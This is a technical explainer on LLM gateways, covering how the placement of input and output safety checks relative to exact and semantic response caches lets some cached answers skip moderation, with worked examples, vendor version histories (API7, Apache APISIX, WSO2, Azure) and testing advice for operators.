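# Safety checks and response caching in LLM gateways: which should run first

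## What happens to a request between the user and the model?

A large language model (LLM) gateway is a proxy server through which an organisation's applications send requests to one or more language models. When applications call the model companies directly, each team in a large organisation has its own access keys, spending limits and safety filters, so many companies manage these in a single gateway instead. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway, which serves more than 12,000 developers and handles roughly 200 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day.

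LLM gateways commonly use filters to inspect what users send and what the model writes back. They also commonly keep finished answers in a response cache and reuse them when the same question comes in again, which saves the price of a model call and usually a few seconds of waiting. If the gateway returns a cached answer before a filter has run, or stores an answer that no filter has seen, text that the company meant to block can reach a user. Whether this can happen depends largely on the order in which the gateway runs these stages.

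### One question, asked twice

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant behind a gateway, and a customer types "How do I reset my password?" The assistant's software combines the question, the shop's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) and any earlier messages into a request, and sends it to the gateway.

The gateway first authenticates the request by checking its key and, in most products, also checks the key's budget and rate limits. The documentation for the LiteLLM gateway, *Life of a Request*, puts these steps before choosing a model and translating the request into that model's format. The key may identify only the application, as at PayPal, where a business application presents its own credential rather than an individual's. Such a gateway can identify a support assistant as the caller, but not the customer using it unless the assistant passes that information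 on.

The gateway then runs the input check, a filter or classifier that inspects the request and returns a verdict. PayPal's version looks for personal and payment data, using pattern rules and a context-aware detection model. Depending on the policy for each use, it can block the request, mask the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic stand-ins that the gateway swaps back when the answer returns. If the check cannot finish, the gateway fails closed, meaning it does not send the request. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that detection is probabilistic and that the check reduces exposure without eliminating it. The password question contains nothing sensitive, so the check allows it.

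The gateway then looks in its response cache. Nobody has asked this question before, so the lookup is a miss, and the gateway calls the model.

The model's answer goes through an output check before the customer sees it. For example, the system in *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, filters input and output separately and works in two modes. In one, the proxy waits for the whole answer and then runs all its filters. In the other, it streams the answer a sentence at a time, checking each complete sentence before releasing it.

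Finally, the gateway stores the answer with a time to live (how long the gateway may reuse it) and delivers it to the customer. With streaming, delivery starts before the answer is complete. For this reason, the APISIX-family gateway plugin documented in API7's *AI Cache* stores a streamed answer only after receiving the signal that marks its end, and discards interrupted streams.

An hour later a second customer asks the same thing. This time the lookup finds the stored answer (a cache hit), and the gateway sends it straight back.

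| Stage | First customer (miss) | Second customer (hit) |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | runs | runs |
| Input check | runs | runs |
| Cache lookup | finds nothing | finds the stored answer |
| Model call | runs | does not run |
| Output check | runs | does not run |
| Cache store | runs | does not run |
| Delivery | new answer | stored answer |

A stage short-circuits the pipeline when it replies immediately and later stages do not run. Here, the second customer receives text that was checked once, an hour earlier, for somebody else and under the rules in force at the time. The input check did run for the second customer, but only because this imaginary shop placed it before the cache lookup. If the lookup came first, a cache hit would skip the input check as well.

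### How gateways chain the stages together

What a hit skips depends on how the gateway links its stages. Three designs are common, and some products mix them.

Many gateways give each plugin a priority number and run the plugins in numerical order. Higher numbers run first in APISIX, according to API7's *Plugins*, while lower numbers run first in Prism, the gateway that Future AGI's *How it works* describes. APISIX also divides its work into phases, and a priority orders plugins only within their own group in a phase. A safety check with a very high priority in the access phase therefore still runs after a low-priority plugin in the earlier rewrite phase. A plugin can also short-circuit a request, which means that it ends the request and the gateway skips the later handlers. In Prism, however, logging, audit, metrics and alerting still run after a cache hit, so a log entry for a request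 is not evidence that the safety checks ran.

Other systems nest their stages, a design called middleware. Each layer receives the request, does some work and calls the next layer. The answer then passes back through the layers in reverse order, and each can act on it again. Microsoft's web framework ASP.NET Core works this way, and Anderson and Smith, in *ASP.NET Core Middleware*, call the order "critical for security, performance, and functionality". LangChain, a toolkit for building LLM applications, applies the same pattern to model calls. According to its *Custom middleware* documentation, a layer may call the next one once (the normal case), several times (to retry) or not at all, and caching is one of the listed uses. Similarly, in Zuplo's *Semantic cache*, a single policy checks the cache on the way in and, after a miss, stores the answer on the way out.

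In nested middleware, a layer short-circuits a request when it does not call the next layer. The layers inside it do not run, but those outside it still process the response on its way back. An output check outside the cache can therefore inspect both stored and new answers, while one inside the cache inspects only new answers. In ASP.NET Core, a layer cannot safely change a response once it has started to go out to the user, so an outer check has to hold the answer until the check has finished. An older case of the same ordering problem involves static files, such as images, which the framework usually serves from a layer that runs before authorisation. Anderson and Smith warn that anyone can read whatever that layer serves.

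The third design separates a request phase from a response phase. Microsoft divides the configuration of its gateway, Azure API Management, into an inbound section for requests, a backend section, an outbound section for responses and a section for errors. It places the lookup for cached LLM answers in the inbound section and the step that stores them in the outbound section. Google's gateway, Apigee, also attaches the lookup to the request flow and the store to the response flow, according to Google Cloud's *Get started with semantic caching policies*.

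After a hit, Azure's ordinary web cache resumes processing immediately after the store step, according to the tutorial *Enabling caching for Azure Mobile Apps with API Management* (2021). If the LLM cache does the same, an output check placed before the store step screens responses before they are cached but does not run on hits. To screen what is returned to the user on both hits and misses, the check must come after the store step.

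Other early replies follow different rules. Microsoft says that Azure's return-response policy cancels the current pipeline. In AISIX, API7's gateway for AI traffic, if a stage replies before the model call, the gateway skips both the call and the later stages, according to API7's *Request Lifecycle and Hooks*. An operator therefore can't tell from the word "short-circuit" in a product's manual whether an output check still runs, and has to find the rule for that product.

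Some systems let operators vary the chain by type of request. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) describes a router whose plugins include safety replies and semantic caching before the model call, and hallucination detection and cache updates after it. One example configuration, for healthcare, strictly redacts personal data and disables caching, while another, for a software developer tool, caches aggressively.

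### When two questions count as the same

Every response cache needs a rule for deciding whether a new request matches an old one. An exact cache uses the strictest rule and reuses an answer only if the two requests are identical after normalisation, which removes differences that should not matter, such as the order of fields. The gateway typically runs the normalised text through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even one word almost certainly gives a different one. The gateway stores the answer under this code, called the cache key, and uses it to look up the answer later.

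API7's plugin computes its cache key from the request's format and body and the chosen model's settings. The cache ignores everything left out of the key, so if the key contains nothing about who is asking, two people who send identical requests get the same answer.

Exact caches miss paraphrases. A semantic cache can catch them because it reuses an answer when the new question is close enough in meaning to an old one. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) gives the example of a customer who types "forgot login credentials" and another who asks how to reset a password, who both want the same help. API7's gateway tries the semantic cache only after the exact cache has missed, which is sensible because each semantic lookup takes extra work.

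That work has three steps:

1. An embedding model converts the question into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The gateway searches its stored questions for the nearest vectors.
3. It compares the best match with a threshold and, if the match is good enough, returns the answer stored with it.

*When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, describes a two-stage matching process in GPTCache, the open-source project that introduced semantic caching for LLMs. A fast search picks a few candidates, then a slower, more accurate model scores each one. The best candidate counts as a hit if its score reaches a threshold, set to 0.8 by default. Azure, Amazon's AWS and Alibaba use a simpler version in which one model handles both stages.

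A toy example with two numbers per vector shows the arithmetic (real embeddings have hundreds or thousands). Let the stored question "How do I reset my password?" have the vector (0.8, 0.6), and let "forgot login credentials" have (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness, is the sum of the products of matching entries:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

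A third question, "What are your opening hours?", has the vector (0.6, −0.8), so its similarity to the stored question is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. With a threshold of 0.9, the second question is a hit and the third is a miss. In a real example from API7, "What is Apache APISIX?" and "Can you explain what Apache APISIX is?" have a similarity of 0.9487, above the threshold of 0.92.

This calculation does not use the stored answer. In an example from *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), two people ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps, and the cache holds the answer "the Matterhorn". That answer is wrong (the tallest is Mont Blanc), but the questions match perfectly, so raising the threshold would not stop the cache from returning it.

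The comparison may not cover the whole request either. An operator can choose which text to embed, and Microsoft recommends removing system messages before the comparison. Two requests can then match even if their system messages differ.

### Why a "low threshold" can mean opposite things

Some products compare vectors by similarity, where a bigger number means a closer match, while others use distance, where a smaller number does. *From Exact Hits to Close Enough* (2026) uses distance, counting a stored vector as a hit if it lies within a set distance of the new one. For the password pair above, the similarity is 0.96 and the straight-line distance is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. For vectors of length 1, the square of the distance equals 2 − 2 × the cosine similarity, so you can calculate either number from the other.

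The convention can differ even within one company. WSO2 has two guides titled *Semantic Caching*. The one for its API Platform gateway sets a minimum similarity, while the one for the older API Manager Classic Gateway sets a maximum distance.

| Product | Stricter setting | Value in the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's Apigee | higher | 0.9 by default |
| WSO2's API Platform gateway | higher | 0.85 as a starting point |
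| WSO2's API Manager Classic Gateway | lower | 0.35 in an example |
| Microsoft's Azure API Management | lower | 0.05 as a starting point |

An operator who copies a similarity threshold from one product to another can loosen the cache badly without noticing. On WSO2's Classic Gateway, 0.35 is a distance, equivalent to a fairly strict cosine similarity of about 0.94. On WSO2's API Platform gateway, 0.35 would be the minimum similarity for a match, and WSO2 advises against going below 0.60 there because the cache starts returning irrelevant answers. Apigee's default of 0.9 would be looser still on Azure, where Microsoft warns of mismatches above 0.2. It is safer to describe this setting as "strict" or "loose" than as "high" or "low", because a higher number makes matching stricter on some products and looser on others.

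### Response caches and prefix caches

Model providers also offer prompt caching, which relies on a prefix cache. This cache is inside the model server and stores intermediate computation for the opening part of a prompt, not finished answers. Coding agents, for example, resend the same long instructions, tool descriptions and conversation history at every turn. PayPal's gateway marks these stable parts for one provider's models, up to that provider's limit of four markers, so that the server can reuse its earlier work on them. It also requests that the provider keep that work for an hour. The model still runs and writes a new answer each time, so a prefix cache hit is no reason to skip the output check. Sharing a prefix cache between customers can still leak information through response times, which is a separate problem from releasing an unscreened answer.

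## Why does the order of checks and caching matter?

"Security before caching" sounds like a single rule, but it covers three separate choices:

1. Does the input check run before the cache lookup, or only after a miss?
2. Does the output check run before the gateway stores an answer, or afterwards?
3. When the gateway finds a stored answer, does it run an output check again before releasing it?

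Each choice has two options, which makes eight possible orderings. A gateway can get one choice right and still leak text because of another.

### One question under eight orderings

Suppose a software company runs an assistant that can search internal documents, and both its security team and its customers use it. The input check lets only the security team ask about unfixed flaws. The output check masks access keys (secret codes that unlock a system) for every reader and withholds descriptions of unfixed flaws from anyone outside the security team.

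An engineer on the security team asks, "Which flaws in version 4 have no fix yet?" The cache has no stored answer, the input check allows the question, and the model writes an answer that lists two flaws and includes an access key copied from an internal document. The output check masks the key, and the engineer reads the rest. All of this happens under every ordering, but what the cache holds afterwards and what the next person receives depend on the ordering.

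An hour later, a customer asks exactly the same question. The cache key in this example contains the question but nothing about who is asking, so the two requests match.

| Input check before lookup? | Output check before store? | Output check on hits? | What the customer receives | What the ordering can let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | a refusal | only what both checks miss |
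| yes | yes | no | a refusal | answers that break an output rule added since they were stored |
| yes | no | yes | a refusal | the access key, to anyone who can read the cache's storage |
| yes | no | no | a refusal | the access key, to the next engineer who asks |
| no | yes | yes | a refusal, from the output check | requests that only the input check would have blocked |
| no | yes | no | the list of flaws | any screened answer, to people who may not ask for it |
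| no | no | yes | a refusal, from the output check | requests that only the input check would have blocked, and the access key in storage |
| no | no | no | the list of flaws and the access key | any stored answer, screened or not |

When the input check runs first, the gateway compares the question with the customer's role and blocks it without reading the cache. When the cache lookup runs first, the gateway finds the engineer's cached answer and never runs the input check that would have blocked the customer.

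Running the output check again on cache hits keeps the list of flaws from the customer here, but only because one of its rules happens to cover the same subject as the input rule. An output check that looked only for access keys would release the list. The check also needs the customer's own role, because if the gateway gives it the role saved with the stored answer, it treats the customer as an engineer and lets the text through.

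The yes–no–no ordering can leak secrets, but the problem is easy to miss because a test with the customer's account passes. The leak appears when a second engineer who is allowed to ask the question does so. The input check allows the request, and the lookup returns the original text with the access key unmasked. Netresearch's *ADR-085* (2026), a design record for the nr-llm software, describes the same underlying mistake in a real product, where one layer stored an answer before the output check had masked any secrets in it, and kept it for 24 hours.

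### Why moving one guardrail is not enough

Some products combine the input check and the output check in one plugin, often called a guardrail. In a nested chain, no single position lets the guardrail check both the question before the cache lookup and the answer before the cache stores it. WSO2's *Policy execution order* describes a gateway that is nested in this way, so a guardrail listed before the cache checks the question before the lookup but checks the answer after the cache has stored it. If the guardrail is listed after the cache, it checks the answer before storage but checks the question only after a cache miss.

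The operator has to place the two checks separately, with the input check outside the cache and the output check inside it. A guardrail outside the cache can still recheck cached answers if the gateway sends them back through the outer layers. In WSO2's gateway, a policy that replies immediately sends its response directly to the client. If that response skips the response policies, a guardrail outside the cache produces the yes–no–no ordering.

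The cache lookup itself can also expose sensitive text. Many gateways with a semantic cache call an outside embedding service to turn each question into a vector. If the lookup runs first, the gateway can send a customer's card number to that service before the input check masks it, even if the lookup misses and the check then blocks the request. An exact cache avoids this problem because the gateway can compute the hash on its own machine.

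### When an old verdict can stand in for a new one

Looking in the cache first is harmless if the skipped safety check would have returned the same verdict. We can work out exactly when that is true.

Write the input check as a function C(t, h, u, p), where t is the text of the question, h is the conversation history, u is the user's permissions and p is the policy version. Suppose that:

- the check is deterministic, so the same four values always give the same verdict
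- the gateway stores an answer only if the input check allowed the question and the output check has screened the answer
- the cache key contains t, h, u and p.

On an exact hit, the new key equals the stored one, so all four values are the same as before. The check is deterministic, and the gateway stores an answer only when the verdict is "allow", so running the check again would return "allow" again.

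The same reasoning applies to the output check, which also reads the model's answer. If the answer, reader and rules are the same, the check would produce the same masked text that the cache already holds.

In the software company's case, adding the user's role to the cache key is enough to stop the leak, even though the lookup still runs first. The customer's key then differs from the engineer's, so the lookup misses and the input check blocks the question.

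The key has to contain everything the check reads, and some checks read more than these four values. A check might count how many suspicious questions a user has sent in the past ten minutes. That count changes with each request, so an old verdict cannot replace a new one. Normalisation can also remove information the check reads. If the gateway converts text to lower case before hashing it, "call Rose Hill" and "call rose hill" share a key, although a filter that uses capital letters to recognise names may treat them differently.

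Cisco AI Defense, a security product, has a component that reuses verdicts in roughly this way. It stores the verdicts of LLM judges (language models that classify text) separately from any answers. The key contains the type of judge, the judge's model, the direction of the traffic and the full text given to the judge, so it includes the user's role if that text mentions it. When the rules reload, the software increases a generation number to invalidate old verdicts. A verdict lasts 30 seconds by default, and the judge runs again on any miss. The other scanners in the pipeline run as usual.

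### How the conditions fail

#### The questions are similar but not equal

The argument fails at its first step for a semantic hit, because the text t is no longer the same. "Which flaws in version 4 have no fix yet?" and "Which flaws in version 4 have a fix?" are close in wording, but the company may want to block the first and publish the answer to the second.

In *Beyond Query Similarity*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested caches on 3,225 pairs of a stored request and a new one. Some pairs differed in the user's authorisation, others in a date, a booking or the result of an earlier action. When the cache relied on similarity alone, 21% of the answers it returned were wrong to reuse at a threshold of 0.70, 6% at 0.95 and 0.8% at 0.99. Ordinary traffic would probably give lower figures, since reuse was wrong in nearly half of the test pairs. The study also counted outdated facts as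 unsafe, so a safety filter would not have flagged all of these cases.

Plain rewording is a smaller risk for clear cases. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) reworded model answers without changing their meaning and gave the versions to six guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise harmful text. Of the answers that a guard model confidently rated safe, fewer than 1% had any rewording that it rated unsafe. Of the answers with middling scores, 24% to 83% had at least one rewording that changed the label, depending on the model. These results suggest that a clear "allow" usually holds for a true paraphrase, while a borderline one often does not. They apply to input checks only by analogy, because the study reworded answers rather than questions.

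#### The user is different, or has different permissions

The example of the engineer and the customer shows what happens when the cache key leaves out the user. Many caches, including the one in the open-source gateway Apache APISIX, leave the user out of the key unless the operator adds it.

Adding a user ID to the cache key does not fully solve the problem, because a person's permissions can change while the ID stays the same. tianpan.co (2026), a practitioner's blog, gives the example of someone who loses access to a shared document and then asks a question about it. The search step would now exclude the document, but a cache hit skips the search and returns the old answer. The key needs to contain the user's current permissions. If the gateway copies a role from a login token issued that morning, an engineer who left the security team at noon still counts as a member.

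*Zanzibar*, by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, describes the system that decides who may open files in Google Drive, Photos and other services. The system is designed to prevent the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new text. If the system checks Bob against an old copy of the list, Bob can read what Charlie added. To prevent this, Zanzibar gives each version of the document a token that encodes a time, and later checks must use permission data at least as recent as that token. The system can otherwise use slightly old data, which keeps it fast. A response cache could similarly record when it stored each answer and ignore any entry older than the user's latest change of permissions.

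#### The key omits the conversation history

Suppose one person has been discussing their own burglar alarm and another a neighbour's. Both then type, "How do I turn it off?" An input check that reads the whole conversation may allow the first person's question and block the second's. By default, the semantic cache in Apache APISIX compares only the latest user message. The two messages are identical, so their similarity is 1 and no threshold can separate them. An exact cache that hashes the whole request avoids this problem.

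#### The classifier varies between runs

Many checks are language models, which can give different verdicts on the same input. One reason is deliberate randomness, which operators can reduce by setting the model's temperature to zero. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that this made LLM judges more consistent but did not remove the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The hardware rounds after each addition, so a different order can slightly change the total, which is sometimes enough to change a close decision.

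On average, verdicts vary little between runs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that two runs of a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict disagreed on 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran a different kind of classifier five times over a grading task. About 3% of cases changed verdict at least once, and all of them had an average score close to the threshold. Grading is not moderation, but one would expect the same pattern from any classifier with a cut-off, with nearly all cases stable and a few borderline ones changing from run to run.

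Caching can make those few cases matter much more. Suppose 20 people ask a borderline question that the input check blocks 90% of the time, with each run independent of the others. If the check runs every time, each person has a 10% chance of getting an answer, so on average 2 of the 20 do. If the cache lookup comes first, the check runs only until it mistakenly lets the question through. The gateway then stores the answer and returns it to everybody who asks afterwards. The nth person therefore has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of getting an answer, and on average about 12 of the 20 do.

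Both orderings use the same classifier with the same error rate. Their outcomes differ because the gateway stores the result of a wrong "allow" but stores nothing after a correct "block".

### How long an old verdict can last

Changed rules are the easiest failure to put into numbers. Suppose the company tightens its rules just after the gateway has stored an answer that the new rules forbid. The answer has a time to live of 24 hours, and five people an hour ask for it. If no check runs on hits and the key does not contain the policy version, the gateway delivers the forbidden answer about

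5 hits per hour × 24 hours = 120 more times.

These figures are illustrative, but the 24-hour lifetime is the default for semantic entries in the Apache APISIX cache. The number of further deliveries is the hit rate multiplied by the entry's remaining lifetime. If the rules change at a random moment in the entry's life, the average is 60 deliveries. With a lifetime of one hour, the maximum is 5.

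Shortening the cache lifetime reduces the number of answers served that were checked only under the old rules. Putting the policy version in the cache key reduces that number to zero, because the next request after a rule change has a different key, misses the cache, and goes through both checks under the new rules. The drawback is that every stored answer becomes unreachable at once, including the many that the new rules still allow.

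Running the input check before the lookup prevents these deliveries only if the new rule applies to questions. Suppose the company decides that answers must no longer name a certain supplier. The questions that lead to those answers may be ordinary, in which case the input check allows them and the gateway still delivers the old text 120 times. An output check on cache hits would catch the old text.

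Two details can extend the period further. First, some caches have several layers with separate lifetimes. In API7's gateway, a semantic hit can copy an old answer into the exact cache, so *Why Semantic AI Caching Needs Policy Boundaries* (API7, 2026) warns that shortening only the exact cache's lifetime does not limit the age of such answers. Second, the rules may change during the several seconds a model may take to answer. If the gateway reads the policy version only when it stores the answer, it labels an answer screened under the old rules with the new version. The gateway can avoid this by reading the version once, before the checks begin, and using it throughout.

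A new model version can have the same effect as a new rule. According to tianpan.co, the new model might refuse a question that the old one answered, but the cache will keep returning the old answer.

### When the cache stores a refusal

Caching can also wrongly deny someone an answer. Suppose the customer asks about the unfixed flaws first and the gateway stores the refusal. When the engineer asks the same question, the gateway returns the stored refusal, even though the engineer is entitled to the answer.

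None of the eight orderings prevents this. If the input check runs first, it correctly allows the engineer's question, and the cache lookup then returns the stored refusal. Running an output check on cache hits does not help, because the check looks for harmful text and a refusal contains none. The gateway has to either avoid caching refusals or include the user's permissions in the cache key.

A gateway can easily avoid caching a refusal that comes from a check, because the gateway itself did the blocking. In the corrected version of nr-llm, for example, a "deny" verdict stops the process before the store step, according to Netresearch. A refusal written by the model is harder to detect, because "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" arrives as an ordinary, successful answer, passes the output check and is cached.

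Some of these refusals are accidents. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined how models' refusals change with the random seed (the starting number for a model's random choices) and the temperature. Even at temperature zero, one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave identical text across five seeds for only 73.4% of prompts. Many of the differences may have been harmless changes of wording, but a model that refuses a question once may answer it on the next attempt. A cache prevents this by returning the same refusal to every retry until the entry expires. If the entry gets five hits an hour and lasts 24 hours, a single accidental refusal would reach about 120 more requests.

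Semantic matching also spreads refusals to neighbouring questions. Pan and colleagues included 399 test pairs based on XSTest, a set of questions designed to reveal when models refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program, but it is worded like a question about violence. Pinneri and Louizos's results are another reason to be careful with "block" verdicts. Of the answers that a guard model confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one rewording that the same model rated safe. A "block" verdict therefore carried over to paraphrases much less reliably than a confident "allow".

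### The case for looking in the cache first

The main argument for checking the cache first is that the stored answer has already passed the safety checks. API7, whose gateway looks in the cache before running its moderation plugins, notes that a reused answer entered the cache after an earlier miss. On that miss, the gateway called the model and ran whatever checks the operator had configured. Repeating those checks would take time and money and return the same result.

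This is a good argument when nothing relevant has changed, because a deterministic filter always gives the same verdict on the same text. If it misses a harmful answer once, it will miss that answer on every later cache hit. Even the best filters miss some harmful material. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 moderation systems and found that the best detected 93–96% of it. Running a filter again adds protection only if its input, rules or random choices have changed.

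Cache-first works well for the online shop's password question because any customer may ask it, everyone should get the same answer, and the answer contains no personal information. The shop loses no protection by doing the lookup first if it uses an exact cache, checks each output before storing it, and includes the policy version in the cache key. Questions about public product documentation and opening hours are similar.

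The argument for serving cached answers without checking them again is weaker when an assistant serves people with different permissions, because the earlier check approved the answer for someone else. It is also weaker for any semantic cache, because the earlier check was run on a different question. Microsoft warns that its semantic cache can return answers that are "incorrect, outdated, or unsafe for the current request". If company policy requires a fresh moderation decision for every request, API7 advises operators to bypass the cache for that traffic or confirm with the company that a different plugin order will work.

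## Which gateways let cached answers skip a check?

API7's gateway now looks in the cache before running its moderation plugins. In version 3.10.2, released on 29 June 2026, one of those plugins ran before the lookup. Version 3.10.3, released on 14 July, runs it after the lookup. Also in July, Netresearch corrected the position of an output check in nr-llm, an extension that connects websites built with the TYPO3 content management system to language models. Both companies have published the old and new order of these steps, and neither reports that anyone's data leaked.

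### How API7 moved a check behind the cache

API7 Gateway is a commercial product built on the open-source gateway Apache APISIX. Its AWS moderation plugin sends text to Amazon Comprehend, which scores the text for toxicity, and blocks the request if the score exceeds a threshold. According to API7, in version 3.10.2 this plugin ran in the rewrite phase, before the cache lookup in the access phase. The plugin therefore checked every request, including those the cache could answer.

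In 3.10.3 the plugin runs in the access phase too, where the plugin with the higher priority number goes first. API7 gives the numbers for the cache and the AWS plugin, and a configuration guide, *ai-content-moderation plugin for Apache APISIX*, gives the other two:

| Plugin | Priority | Task |
|---|---|---|
| AI Proxy | 1040 | prepares the request for the chosen model |
| AI Cache | 1035 | looks for a stored answer |
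| AWS moderation | 1031 | checks the request with Amazon's service |
| Aliyun moderation | 1029 | checks the request with Alibaba Cloud's service |

On a cache hit, the cache plugin replies and the gateway never runs the two moderation plugins. API7 says a hit also skips its plugin for Lakera Guard, a third moderation service. The plugins' checks on the model's answer do not run either, because a hit involves no model call.

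Accounts differ slightly on where the AWS plugin used to run. In an issue on APISIX's GitHub page, the contributor janiussyafiq lists it at priority 1050 in the access phase, not the rewrite phase. The check would still have run before the cache, because 1050 is higher than the cache's priority of 1035.

#### Why API7 moved it

The change was about which text the plugin checks and had nothing to do with caching. The old plugin sent Amazon the application's raw request in JSON, a text format that wraps the user's words in field names, settings and punctuation. According to the *API7 Gateway Release Notes* (2026), the new one waits for the gateway to identify the request's AI format, then checks the decoded prompt that the model will read.

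This makes the check more accurate. JSON allows a sender to replace any letter with a numeric code, so "kill" can appear as "\u006bill". The model receives the ordinary word, but a filter that reads the raw text may not recognise it. The new plugin can also write its refusal in the format the application expects from its model provider.

The plugin has to run after AI Proxy, which has priority 1040, to read the decoded prompt. That explains why its priority had to be below 1040, but not below 1035. Going by these numbers, a priority between 1036 and 1039 would have put the check after the proxy and before the cache. The gateway would then have paid for a call to Amazon on every cache hit, which the current order avoids.

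#### What changed for users

Suppose a prompt scores 0.4 for toxicity and the threshold is 0.5. The check allows it, the model answers and the gateway stores the answer. The operator then lowers the threshold to 0.3. If someone sends the same prompt again, version 3.10.2 blocks it, because the check runs before the lookup. Version 3.10.3 returns the stored answer until it expires, which by default takes an hour for an exact match. The moderation threshold is not part of the cache key, so changing it does not cause a cache miss.

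Version 3.10.3 also lets the cache store complete streamed answers and, if the operator turns it on, match questions by meaning. In 3.10.2, the cache ignored streamed answers and reused an answer only for an identical request. With semantic matching, the cache can answer a question that no moderation plugin has ever checked.

The AWS change was easy to miss. The release notes for 3.10.3 describe it as a feature, do not mention its effect on cached answers, and do not list it among the upgrade warnings. API7 explained the effect 13 days later in a blog post about semantic caching.

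#### What API7 advises

API7 tells operators to bypass the cache where policy requires a fresh verdict, and to test moderation with the exact plugin settings they will use in production. The tests should cover safe and unsafe prompts, cache hits and misses, streaming, provider errors and moderation timeouts. API7 also recommends an upgrade test that compares AWS moderation on hits and misses.

The threshold example above works as such a test. An operator can send a harmless prompt, lower the threshold until the plugin would block that prompt, and send it again. If the second response contains the original answer and the header `X-AI-Cache-Status: HIT`, the check did not run.

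Since version 3.10.4, the `Apisix-Plugins` debugging header can also help, because it lists the plugins that ran, in order and with their phases. If the list for a cache hit shows the cache plugin in the access phase but no moderation plugin, the request received no new input check. The header is less useful for output checks because, as Apache APISIX (2026) warns in its announcement of version 3.18.0, entries for phases after the headers are sent are inferred and do not prove that those phases ran.

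Under this order, when Redis, the database that holds the cached answers, is unavailable, the gateway treats every request as a miss and sends it through moderation. Users may then get refusals for prompts that the gateway was answering from the cache a minute earlier. An operator investigating the refusals would probably suspect the moderation service first.

#### Later versions and Apache APISIX

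The release notes list no further change to this order as of version 3.10.11, released on 19 November 2026. Version 3.10.5 gave the AWS plugin an optional check on the model's answer, but this check, like the other output checks, does not run on a cache hit.

Open-source APISIX also uses this order. Version 3.18.0, announced on 20 August 2026, introduced the cache plugin and moved the AWS plugin from priority 1050 to 1031. No earlier APISIX release had this cache, so cached answers have skipped these plugins from the start, and users did not lose a check that used to run on them.

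The 3.18.0 announcement lists the move as a breaking change. It suggests testing an allowed prompt, a denied prompt and a request in an unrecognised format, but not a repeated prompt that the cache could answer. Apache APISIX's tutorial, *Cache LLM responses with Redis*, is clearer. It warns that a cache hit bypasses every guardrail plugin with a lower priority, and tells operators to invalidate old answers when a guardrail's policy changes. The project still marks the tutorial as awaiting validation.

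### Can the cache store a refusal, or the answer it replaced?

When the AWS plugin blocks something, it sends the refusal with HTTP status 200 (success) unless the operator chooses another code. Apache APISIX's *ai aws content moderation* explains that client libraries can then read the refusal as a normal model reply. Before APISIX 3.18.0, the default was 400, an error code.

Whether a response is cached also depends on its status code. According to API7, after a cache miss the gateway stores a response if it has status 200 and is within the size limit, which is 1 MiB by default in Apache APISIX. A refusal with status 400 is therefore not cached, but one with status 200 can be, unless another rule excludes it.

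Whether one does depends on which check refused.

If the input check blocks a request, the gateway never calls the model. API7 says the gateway caches responses after forwarding the request to the model. Read literally, this means the check's refusal isn't cached, but neither API7 nor the APISIX project says so explicitly.

If the output check blocks an answer, the model has already replied with status 200 and the plugin has replaced the answer with a refusal. The cache could then hold the refusal, the original answer or nothing. A stored refusal would be a nuisance, but a stored original would be much worse because no moderation plugin runs on cache hits. The blocked answer would then reach the next user whose request matches the cached one, even though the first user saw only a refusal.

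The documentation does not specify which of these happens, but the design gives some reason for concern. According to janiussyafiq, each moderation plugin reads the model's original text from a shared variable, even if an earlier plugin has already rewritten the response. The plugins also had no shared signal for recording that one of them had flagged an answer. A cache would store the original text if it copied the same variable, or if it captured the response in the same phase as the moderation plugins, where its higher priority would make it run before them.

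An operator can test a gateway by making the output check block a harmless answer, sending the same request twice and comparing the responses. A second response marked as a miss means the cache stored nothing, while a hit shows whether it stored the refusal or the original answer. Changing the refusal's status code to 400 should keep refusals out of the cache, but the client application would get an error. This change would not help if the cache had already stored the original answer.

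Streaming can also let a flagged answer into the cache. In the AWS plugin's default streaming mode, the user receives the whole answer as the model writes it, and the plugin attaches a risk level only to the last piece, too late to withhold the earlier ones. A flagged stream still ends normally, so it meets the published conditions for storage, and later users could receive the same text from the cache. The alternative mode checks the stream in batches and replaces the rest of the answer after a violation, but it can't withdraw the pieces already sent.

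### When a check was off at the time

A gateway that looks in the cache before running safety checks relies on the check that ran on the original cache miss. If that check was switched off, unavailable or faulty, the gateway can keep returning the cached answer even after someone fixes the problem.

The recommended way to introduce Lakera Guard in APISIX can let cached answers skip its check. The 3.18.0 announcement suggests that operators start in alert mode, where the plugin records its verdicts but lets flagged text through, and that they also let traffic through if Lakera's service fails. After reviewing the false positives, they switch selected routes to blocking. This is a sensible rollout, but answers flagged during the trial meet the published conditions for caching. After the switch, the gateway could keep returning them until they expired, by default after one hour in the exact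 cache and 24 hours in the semantic cache. Operators can prevent this by clearing the cache when they turn blocking on, or by leaving caching off during the trial.

A short outage can have a similarly long effect. If Lakera's service is unreachable for ten minutes and the plugin fails open, the gateway caches unscreened answers, and a semantic match can return them for the next day. If the plugin fails closed, it blocks the traffic, so no unscreened answers reach the cache.

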